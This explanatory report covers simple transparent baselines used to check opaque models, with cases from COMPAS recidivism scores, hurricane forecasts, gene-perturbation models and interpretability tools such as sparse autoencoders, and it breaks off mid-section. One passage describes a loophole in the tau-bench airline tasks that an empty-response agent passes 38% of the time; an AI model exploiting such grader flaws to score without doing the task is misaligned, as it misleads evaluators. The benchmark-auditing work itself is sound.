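# Simple transparent baselines as reference points for checking opaque models

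## What a simple baseline is and what it can check

A simple baseline is a rule that a person can read and recompute by hand, used as a point of comparison for a more complicated model. One example is "predict that nobody will default", and another is a scorecard that adds a point for each warning sign in a loan application. Researchers have long used such rules to find out whether a method's added complexity is justified. The rules also help people who must supervise a model whose workings they cannot follow, because they can compare the model's outputs with those of a rule they understand.

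A model is opaque if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as with deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it well enough if the company published it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) points out that when a model is too complex to inspect, auditors have to go by its behaviour. They feed in cases and look at the outputs. Outsiders are in much the same position with a secret model. This report calls a model's output on a single case a judgment,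 whether it is a score, a label, a grade or a ranking.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Monitoring means comparing outputs with benchmarks such as performance thresholds or professional norms. Interventions range from flagging one case to retraining the system. An overseer needs the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to act, and a baseline helps only with the understanding.

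### From a constant answer to a linear model

The crudest baseline ignores the case and always gives the same answer. For example, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, from the programming library scikit-learn, can return the most common class every time. This is 75% accurate on a toy set of four cases, three of which are in the same class. A slightly more informative baseline is the base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened, used as the probability for every new case. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, the forecast for each coming day is a 30% chance of rain.

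A single-feature rule uses one fact about the case. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) describes a program that builds one rule per feature and keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. The paper compares this rule with C4, a leading program of the time for building decision trees, on 16 datasets. On 14 of them, the single-feature rule was on average only 3.1 percentage points less accurate. On the other two it was far less accurate, with 67.6% against C4's 99.2% on one of them. On two datasets where C4 had only a slim lead, the single-feature rule was less accurate than the constant answer. A more complex baseline is not always a stronger one, so it is worth computing the simpler ones too.

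The next kind of baseline is the short scorecard, which gives points for a handful of facts and adds them up. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013) has one for breast tumours. It adds the ratings for clump thickness, uniformity of cell size and bare nuclei, subtracts 10, and classes the tumour as malignant if the result is positive. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) has another for judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial without bail. It uses only age, worth 0 to 8 points, and the number of court dates the defendant has missed, worth 0 to 10. With a cut-off of 10.5, a 22-year-old with one missed date scores 6 + 6 = 12 and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record scores 2 + 6 = 8 and is released without bail. By the researchers' estimates, this scorecard performed almost identically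 to a random forest that used 64 features and pooled the outputs of 1,000 decision trees.

A scorecard is a linear model with small whole-number weights. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, which in general can be any number, and adds the results. Jung and colleagues started from a logistic regression, a model of this family that turns the weighted sum into a probability. They rescaled its weights so that the largest became 10, then rounded them. A person with a calculator can check a linear model with few inputs, but this becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

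The random control, which falls outside this scale, is a copy of the tool under test in which random values replace something the tool would normally have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such copies of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a small number of active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. In one version they fixed the dictionary at random and trained the rest. They reasoned that if the usual scores reflect meaningful learning, the fully trained tool should score much higher. On an automated measure of how interpretable the features are, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained tool 0.90. Nobody could recompute this control by hand, because it has tens of thousands of random directions, but it is transparent in the looser sense that a person knows for certain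 that one part of it has learned nothing.

### Two hard cases

A readable rule with 40 terms may not be a simple baseline. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This property is called simulatability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) restates it as being able to inspect the whole model at once and work out its output. An unwieldy list of rules can fail this test even if each line is in plain English, and Lipton allows that a compact neural network might be more transparent than such a list. How much a person has to calculate depends largely on the rule's structure. A decision tree with 40 endpoints may need only five or six questions for any one applicant, whereas a sum of 40 terms requires calculating all 40 every time.

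Longer forms are also more likely to contain data-entry errors. Rudin observes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms, which have 130-odd factors, will contain at least one error. At the same rate, about a third of 40-item forms and about 3% of three-item forms would contain one. A 40-term rule is a borderline case because someone can patiently verify a single output, which is enough for some purposes, but hardly anyone could look at the rule and foresee where it will fail.

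The other hard case is a one-line formula with an opaque input, such as "refuse the loan if the vendor's risk score is above 70". This is not a transparent baseline. Lipton describes a second kind of transparency, in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and notes that it rules out models built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. Someone checking the formula can confirm that 74 is more than 70 but cannot tell how the vendor calculated the 74. If the model under review also uses the vendor's score, an error in the score can push both results the same way.

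A rule that passes these tests is readable, but it can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits rule that rejects anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

### Yardstick, control and warning

A simple baseline helps show whether an opaque model adds anything. Rudin compares COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, with a list of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and prior offences. She reports that the two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. Accordingly, one of her policy proposals is that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

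A carelessly built baseline makes the model look better than it should. The comparison also requires a record of the true outcomes for the same cases, which often doesn't exist. Jung and colleagues could see whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether those required to post bail would have come back if the judge had released them instead. They estimated these outcomes by assuming that defendants with similar files were similar in other ways too, then tested how much hidden differences could change the result. Lenders have the same problem because they can't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

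A baseline used as a control checks the test rather than the model. It should lack whatever the test is meant to measure, so a good test should give it a low score. In the benchmark τ-bench, for example, some tasks ask an AI agent to serve airline customers. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader records a success if the agent leaves the booking data unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. According to the paper, a sound benchmark should meet two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and a positive result should mean that the agent solved the task. The empty agent shows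 that some airline tasks fail the first condition, because it passes them without knowing any ticketing rules.

Using a control this way assumes that it lacks the ability being tested. An empty reply certainly lacks it, but a half-random sparse autoencoder might not, because the parts that still train might learn something useful. A high score for the control discredits the test, but a low score rules out only one particular fault.

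A baseline can serve as a warning by flagging cases where its answer differs from the model's, so that a person can review them. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality readings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. According to Rudin, the model rated the air as good while several other models rated it as dangerous. The disagreement was a reason to check the readings, but it did not by itself show which was wrong. People also found their cars covered in ash, which suggested that BreezoMeter's was.

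Disagreement between the baseline and the model works as a warning only if they tend to fail on different cases. If both make the same error on a case, their answers match and there is no warning. Someone must also have the time and further information to settle the cases where they disagree.

### Mimics, correct answers and human comparison groups

A simple baseline differs from a mimic model, which is a transparent model trained to reproduce an opaque model's outputs rather than the real outcomes. A mimic model also copies the opaque model's mistakes, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the opaque model is right.

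A baseline's predictions can be wrong, and they are scored against the outcome just as the model's are. When people wrote the answers used for scoring, those answers may also be unreliable. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that when people re-answered questions from a set of common AI tests, their responses often disagreed with the official labels.

"Human baseline" is an established term for a group of people who do the same tasks as the model. Such a group can't replace a simple baseline, because no one can recompute a person's answer by hand. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses both kinds of comparison to test how well AI systems design experiments. On each task's scale, 0 is a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat, and 1 is the best attempt by a human expert. A system's score therefore shows both whether it has done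 anything worthwhile and how it compares with a specialist. The comparison with people depends heavily on who is chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields and kept the best result per task, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers run and report them.

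### Counting errors, and a loan example

Most comparisons use a few measures. The error rate is the share of cases in which the label is wrong. A false positive is a case that the model flags although the event never happens, such as a borrower marked as likely to default who would have repaid. A false negative is the reverse, such as a borrower marked as safe who defaults. The two errors can have very different consequences, but the error rate counts them equally.

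AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Error rate and AUROC can give quite different impressions of the same model. In one of Holte's datasets, 95.2% of the cases belong to a single class, so always predicting that class gives an error rate of only 4.8%, but an AUROC of 0.5 because every case gets the same score.

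Much of what follows uses the example of a lender with 10,000 loan applicants and an opaque model that labels each applicant as likely to default or not. A loan officer also keeps a scorecard that gives one point each for a high debt ratio, repeated late payments and a low average age of accounts. These three items are among the inputs that Lipton lists for the FICO credit score. The scorecard labels applicants with two or more points "likely to default".

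The lender knows from past loans that the scorecard gives the wrong label in 20% of cases. Those records cover only people who received a loan, but suppose the figure holds for all 10,000 applicants. Nobody yet knows the model's error rate on this group, because none of the loans has ended. The officer has the scorecard's label and the model's label for every applicant, and a count of how often they differ.

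## Measuring what an opaque model adds to a simple rule

Suppose that all 10,000 loans have now ended. The scorecard mislabelled 2,000 applicants, and the opaque model mislabelled 1,500. The skill score gives the improvement as the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

skill score = 1 − model error / baseline error = 1 − 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.25

The model made a quarter fewer errors than the scorecard. A model with no errors scores 1, one that ties with the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score, which has no lower limit. With 3,000 errors, the lender's model would have scored −0.5.

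The formula works for errors measured in any unit, such as dollars or miles, as long as both methods are tested on the same cases. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the errors are. Cutting errors from 2% to 1% gives a skill score of 0.5, while cutting them from 40% to 30% gives only 0.25 but corrects ten times as many cases. The score also depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as hurricane forecasting shows.

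### Hurricane forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's position and wind strength up to five days ahead. After the season, it checks the forecasts against what happened. For position, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline called CLIPER5, a statistical model that combines climatology (how past storms behaved) with persistence (what the storm is already doing, such as its current motion). CLIPER5 uses no information about the state of the atmosphere, so the center treats the model's errors as those of a forecast with no skill.

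In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts missed the storm's position by 53.4 nautical miles on average, and CLIPER5 missed by 190.6. The skill score is 1 − 53.4/190.6, or 72%.

That year the center also used AI models in its real-time work for the first time. The table compares several forecasts on the same set of cases, which excludes the first two storms because Google DeepMind's model was not yet available. Errors are in nautical miles, and the skill scores are calculated from them.

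| Forecast | Error at 48 hours | Skill | Error at 120 hours | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 (baseline) | 191.0 | 0% | 428.8 | 0% |
| GFS, the main US physics-based model | 78.9 | 59% | 362.3 | 16% |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 52.5 | 73% | 162.4 | 62% |
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 74% | 168.5 | 61% |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 78% | 173.1 | 60% |

DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official forecasts up to three days ahead and about as accurate after that. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate from two days onwards.

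A baseline also helps to separate bad forecasting from a difficult year. The official 48-hour forecasts of wind speed were off by 13.7 knots in 2025, compared with 10.0 over the previous five years. The wind speed baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, in a season when an unusually high share of forecasts involved rapidly strengthening storms. Skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's, rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. A model can also add a great deal on one quantity and nothing on another. The European Centre's global model had a skill of 66% for the storm's position at 48 hours but −6% for wind speed, where its error was 24.3 knots and the baseline's was 22.9 on the same cases.

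Some critics have argued that these baselines measure a season's difficulty poorly and that a combination of good models would be a better standard. The center answers that from 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official errors at 24 hours. At five days they explained only 23%. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baselines imperfect but suitable for a whole season, and less useful for a single storm.

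By the critics' standard, the DeepMind model's skill at 48 hours, measured against HCCA, is 21% (1 − 41.4/52.5) rather than 78%. Both figures are correct, but the 78% includes nearly everything that atmospheric observations and decades of modelling have added to climatology. The 21% is closer to what someone who already has a good combination of models would gain.

### Why crude formulas are hard to beat

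CLIPER5 is a weak baseline for a modern weather model, but simple rules have done much better in predictions about people. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected some 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes. The formula did at least as well in all but one, although Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule it after learning a rare, decisive fact, such as a broken leg. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) cite a later meta-analysis of 41 studies, which found that statistical methods were reliably better than human judgment across a range of outcomes.

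Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showing that a formula often predicts well even if its weights haven't been fitted to data. Dawes put all the predictors on the same scale, reversed them where necessary so that higher values always indicated a better outcome, and added them up. In one dataset of graduate students' grades, human judges' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. A regression with fitted weights reached 0.57 on fresh data, and the equal-weight sum reached 0.60.

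Part of the explanation is that predictors usually overlap. Take two predictors, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Suppose the best possible formula gives x₁ twice the weight of x₂. The correlation between that ideal sum, 2x₁ + x₂, and the plain sum, x₁ + x₂, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

4.5 / √(7 × 3) ≈ 0.98

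If the ideal formula has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, the plain sum's correlation is 0.60 × 0.98, or about 0.59. Ignoring a twofold difference in importance lowers the correlation by only 0.01. If the predictors had been uncorrelated, the loss would have been 0.03, which is still small.

The other part is that nobody has the ideal weights, so an analyst has to make noisy estimates of them from past cases. With 50 past cases in this example, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is about as large as the difference itself, so the regression would give the larger weight to the wrong predictor in roughly one sample in six. Overlap makes this worse, because when two predictors rise and fall together, the data contain little evidence about which matters more. Equal weights are slightly wrong, but they have no estimation error. *Psychological AI* similarly describes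 the rounded weights of bail scorecards as sacrificing precision to improve prediction.

Fitted weights can clearly outperform equal weights when there is enough data. In another of Dawes's datasets, where the task was to distinguish neurosis from psychosis in several hundred patients, regression reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Equal weighting also requires someone to know which predictors to include and whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, and it works best when the outcome rises or falls steadily with each predictor. Age and criminal record fit this description fairly well as predictors of rearrest, so a short formula should be competitive there.

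### COMPAS against two facts

COMPAS belongs to the company equivant, formerly Northpointe. Courts had used it on more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the core version of COMPAS as two models, one for violent reoffending and one for general reoffending. Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents have ever been to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Each model gives a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

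Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) recounts the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to eluding an officer after driving a car used in a shooting. The judge looked at a high-risk COMPAS score and sentenced Loomis to six years. Loomis appealed because nobody could examine how the score worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, saying the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but it urged caution with such tools.

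In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS against people with little or no expertise and against a very simple formula. They had records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including whether each one reoffended within two years. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen defendants, giving each person's age, sex, current charge and past criminal record. Online participants each read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each person would reoffend. Twenty participants judged each defendant, so the researchers could take a majority vote.

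Individual participants were right about 62% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A linear model with only two inputs, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, was also right 67% of the time.

Since 48% of the 1,000 defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. Relative to that constant prediction, COMPAS has a skill score of 1 − 35/48, or 0.27, and the two-input formula has a score of 1 − 33/48, or 0.31. Relative to the two-input formula, COMPAS scores 1 − 35/33, or −0.06, which is best read as a tie because the gap is only two percentage points. Dressel and Farid's more complicated models did not improve on the two-input formula either. According to Route Fifty, Farid interprets this to mean that the available facts contain no further signal.

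The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score, which has only six inputs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, also say in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS records count towards the overall risk score. If so, the result is less surprising, because the comparison was between two inputs and six rather than two and 137.

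The company also objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-input formula on the same sample, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Lin and colleagues later avoided this problem in a similar comparison by fitting a logistic regression to 6,214 of the Broward defendants and testing it on the other 1,000. The regression was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. It had a few more inputs than Dressel and Farid's, but it was still a short formula. The test doesn't show whether the regression would do as well in another county.

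### How the human comparison was set up

Newspapers mostly focused on the amateurs who had matched a commercial product. Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a handful of facts, nearly all of them useful, whereas a judge also has to deal with lawyers' statements, victims' statements and the defendant's demeanour. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges may never find out. About half the defendants in the sample reoffended, so participants who ignored the base rate lost little accuracy.

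The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. They used the original Broward data, a version in which the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime, and two datasets scored with a different risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Only some participants received feedback. In the LSI-R datasets, some saw only a few basic facts and others saw a richer description with ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use.

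Under the original conditions, participants were right 64% of the time, close to the original result. When they predicted violent rearrest, which happened in only 11% of cases, they were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS and the researchers' own regression were both right 89% of the time. Participants kept overestimating the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare violent rearrest was.

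Predicting that nobody will be rearrested is also right 89% of the time, so COMPAS has a skill score of about zero here on error rate. To see what the tools add, Lin and colleagues measured how well the tools rank people by risk. In the LSI-R dataset with the lower base rate, they calculated the share of eventual reoffenders who were in the half of the group each method rated riskiest. The share was 58% for participants with the richer descriptions, 74% for the LSI-R, and 80% for the researchers' regression, compared with 50% by chance. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely changed its yes-or-no accuracy, since few people had an estimated risk above 50% with or without those facts.

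*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak 2019) found another difference in Dressel and Farid's own data. The share of participants who predicted that a defendant would reoffend, such as 80%, can be read as the crowd's estimate of the probability. These estimates were often too extreme. A logistic regression gave probabilities much closer to the actual rates of reoffending, and a more complex model that combined many decision trees was slightly better.

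These replies weaken the claim that untrained people are as good as algorithms in realistic conditions, but they count much less against the simple formula. Lin and colleagues' regressions matched or beat the established tools in the comparisons above, which if anything strengthens the case that a court could use a formula it can read.

### The average cell as a competitor

Biologists have had a similar argument over much larger models. They want to predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's gene expression, meaning how active each gene is, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Several groups have trained foundation models, large neural networks that learn general patterns from data on millions of cells, and some have reported that these models can predict such changes.

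In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately crude rules. One test used an experiment in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The team trained the deep learning models on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

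The "no change" rule predicts that a treated cell looks just like an untreated one. The additive rule adds up the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale:

predicted expression for A and B together = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither

For example, if A alone raises some gene by 2 units and B alone raises it by 1, the rule predicts a rise of 3. The rule uses no data from pairs. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this rule, measured as the distance between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most active genes. Other measures and other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

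By definition, the additive rule never predicts an interaction, where the effect of altering two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are often what interests biologists most. The team found 5,035 among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%, so a rule can miss all of them and still have a low average error. They therefore also scored the models on finding interactions, leaving out the additive rule, and no model did better than the "no change" baseline. The deep models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong. For most genes, several models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes the researchers had altered.

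In another test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a single gene that was absent from their training data. The crudest baseline was the average expression across all the alterations in the training set, which gives the same prediction whichever gene is altered. None of the deep models consistently beat this baseline or a simple linear model.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested whether the foundation models had learned anything useful that their final prediction step failed to use. They extracted the internal descriptions of genes from two of the models and put them into the linear model. The linear model then did as well as or better than the foundation model it was compared with, but it did not consistently beat a version that learned its gene descriptions from the experiment's own data. A linear model that had first learned from gene alterations in a different cell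 line consistently beat everything else. This suggests that the right kind of data helped more than a large network did.

### Why squared error favours the average

Two replies to results of this kind focus on how researchers measure error. In *Systema* (2025), Viñas Torné and colleagues point out that treated cells often differ from untreated ones in the same general way whichever gene is altered. Many alterations slow a cell's growth, for example. The average captures this shared difference very well, and that alone is enough for a good score on common measures. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues argue that some measures can barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one.

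A small made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose that every alteration raises exactly one of four genes by 4 units, with each gene equally likely to be the one raised. The average prediction is then a rise of 1 unit in every gene. Its squared error is (4 − 1)² for the gene that rose plus 1² for each of the other three, or 12. Now suppose a model picks one gene and predicts a rise of 4 units in it and no change in the others. Its squared error is 0 if it picks the right gene and 32 if it doesn't (4² for the gene it missed plus 4² for the gene it picked). A model that is right 60% of the time therefore has an average squared error of 0.4 × 32 = 12.8, which is worse than the average prediction's 12, even though the average prediction can't be used to tell which gene will rise.

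Squared error weights large misses so heavily that hedged predictions tend to score better. If the same model's predictions were adjusted for uncertainty, they would be 2.4 for the gene it picked (60% of 4) and about 0.53 for each of the others. The error would then be 9.4, which is lower than the error from predicting the average. This partly supports the critics of deep learning, because a model that has useful information and hedges properly should beat the average even on squared error. Losing to the average shows that something is wrong with the predictions, but they may still contain information about individual genes.

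Noise makes the differences harder to see. Add 1,000 genes that never respond, each with random measurement error that contributes 0.1 to the squared error on average. Every prediction so far gets another 100 points of error, including a perfect one:

| Prediction | Error on four genes | Error with noise | Skill score against the average | Scaled between controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 116 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
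| Average | 12 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident model, right 60% of the time | 12.8 | 112.8 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Same model, hedged | 9.4 | 109.4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Perfect | 0 | 100 | 0.11 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the skill scores would think that the hedged model had achieved almost nothing. But even a perfect model gets just 0.11, because no model can predict random measurement error. A positive control, a comparison known to be good, shows how high a measure can go. With a negative control at the other end, here the average, the scaled score is

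(negative control's error − model's error) / (negative control's error − positive control's error)

For the hedged model this is (112 − 109.4) / (112 − 100), or 0.22. The skill score is the special case in which the positive control has no error.

In a real experiment nobody has perfect predictions to use as a positive control. A natural substitute is a repeat of the same experiment, but the repeat is also noisy. In the made-up case, a second measurement would have an error of about 200 on the 1,000 unresponsive genes, much worse than the average. Using the repeat for genes that clearly respond and the average for the rest brings the error back to about 100. Miller and colleagues similarly built their positive control by blending repeat measurements with the average. Such a control is only an approximate ceiling, and a very good model could exceed it.

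The two replies reach different conclusions. Viñas Torné and colleagues studied ten datasets and found that, once they removed the shared difference, predicting the effects of untested alterations was much harder than it had appeared from the usual scores. This result counts against the deep models. Miller and colleagues found that deep models do beat uninformative baselines on measures that separate their positive and negative controls well.

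This conflicts with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues less than the titles suggest. A model can carry some information about individual genes and still have a larger squared error than a constant, as the confident model does. The harder question of whether deep models can reliably beat the best simple rules that vary from gene to gene remains open. The linear model that learned from another cell line would be a more demanding baseline than the average.

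### From a tie to "the complexity adds nothing"

Both disputes involve the same argument, that if a simple baseline matches an opaque model, the model's complexity adds nothing. It has several premises:

1. The baseline and the model had the same data.
2. Researchers set up and tuned both with equal care.
3. The error measure captures what matters to the people using the predictions.
4. The baseline did as well as the model on that measure.

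A baseline that matches the model while using less information strengthens the case that the model adds little, but a baseline with better information can hide a real advantage of the model. The hurricane center guards against this by running CLIPER5 on the estimates of a storm's position and motion that forecasters had at the time. A version that uses records corrected after the storm has substantially lower errors, so it would be an unfair baseline for live forecasts. In the COMPAS case, the simple formulas were fitted to data on defendants from the same county as the test cases, which may have given them an edge over a product that courts use across the country.

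Unequal data also make it harder to interpret a win for the opaque model. When DeepMind's model beats CLIPER5, the gain comes from both its information about the atmosphere and its method, and the skill score doesn't separate the two. To measure what the complexity adds, researchers have to give a simpler model the same inputs, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did when they put the foundation models' gene descriptions into a linear model.

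It is hard to guarantee that baselines get as much care as a new model, because the model's developers usually run both and have little reason to improve the baselines. They may leave a baseline on its default settings, give it less data than the model, or choose a competitor meant for another task. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspect that some earlier papers on gene prediction had comparisons that were too easy. One competitor in those papers, CPA, was never meant to predict the effects of unseen alterations. The linear model in the paper on scGPT, one of the foundation models, appears to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen. If so, beating it is weak evidence that scGPT would beat linear models in general.

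In a fair test, researchers tune several baselines on the same data as the model and report the strongest. They should choose it before looking at the test results, because if they pick the best of 50 simple rules by test score, that rule will look better than it is.

Careless testing can also understate the opaque model's performance. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used default settings and limited additional training to three days per model, but they asked the original developers to review their code to reduce this risk. CPA's developers sent a correction, which the team did not use because it made the results worse.

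The error measure is often the weakest part of the argument. COMPAS tied with a constant answer on violent rearrest when Lin and colleagues counted correct labels, but a judge or probation office may care more about how people rank by risk. The additive rule has the lowest average error for pairs of genes, yet it is useless to a biologist looking for interactions. The measure should suit the decision the predictions will inform. Researchers should preferably choose it in advance, since anyone who tries enough measures can probably find one that makes either the model or the baseline look better.

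Even the tie may be uncertain. With 1,000 defendants, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a test of that size can miss a difference of one or two points. Across a million assessments, a one-point difference would affect 10,000 people. Holsinger and colleagues make a similar complaint about the comparison with humans, in which COMPAS beat individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin that Dressel and Farid played down.

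Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only the task that the researchers tested. A formula based on age and previous convictions can't replace the other items on the COMPAS questionnaire, which are meant to identify needs such as drug treatment or job training. Equivant welcomes the tie as further evidence that COMPAS predicts reasonably well. That is a fair reading of the accuracy figures, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret score to a formula that defendants can check for themselves.

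## Random and simple controls for interpretability tools

Explanations of neural networks are hard to check because nobody has a record of what the network was really doing. People have therefore tended to trust interpretability tools, which try to describe a network's inner workings in terms people understand, when their results look sensible. But a sensible-looking explanation can come from the data that went into the network or from the reader's imagination.

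A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. A map that traces the outline of a dog doesn't show that the classifier recognised the dog's shape, because a simple edge detector would trace the same outline without using the classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods gave nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been showing what the classifiers had learned.

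A year later, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a similar control for probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the network may represent that property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network could not have learned those labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. They suggested judging a probe by how much better it does on the real task than on the arbitrary one.

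### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the last few years, much of this testing has focused on sparse autoencoders. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers generally think that a single number often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one doesn't help much.

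The hope is that each activation x is a sum of a few meaningful ingredients:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is a direction that stands for one feature, such as "legal language", and for any one token nearly all the a's are zero. There can be far more features than there are numbers in the list. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without being told what they are. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

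z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc acts as a detector for one feature, b_enc shifts the detectors' responses up or down, and g turns weak responses into zeros. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, and together they make up the dictionary. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

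‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation perfectly using the wrong directions. For example, an activation x = (3, 4) and a dictionary with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) allow two exact reconstructions, 3A + 4B and 5C. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours C. If the network had combined two separate ideas, A and B, then C is the wrong answer, but the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal this because it is zero either way. Having many activations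 helps, because A will sometimes appear without B, but it doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested how serious this problem is on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

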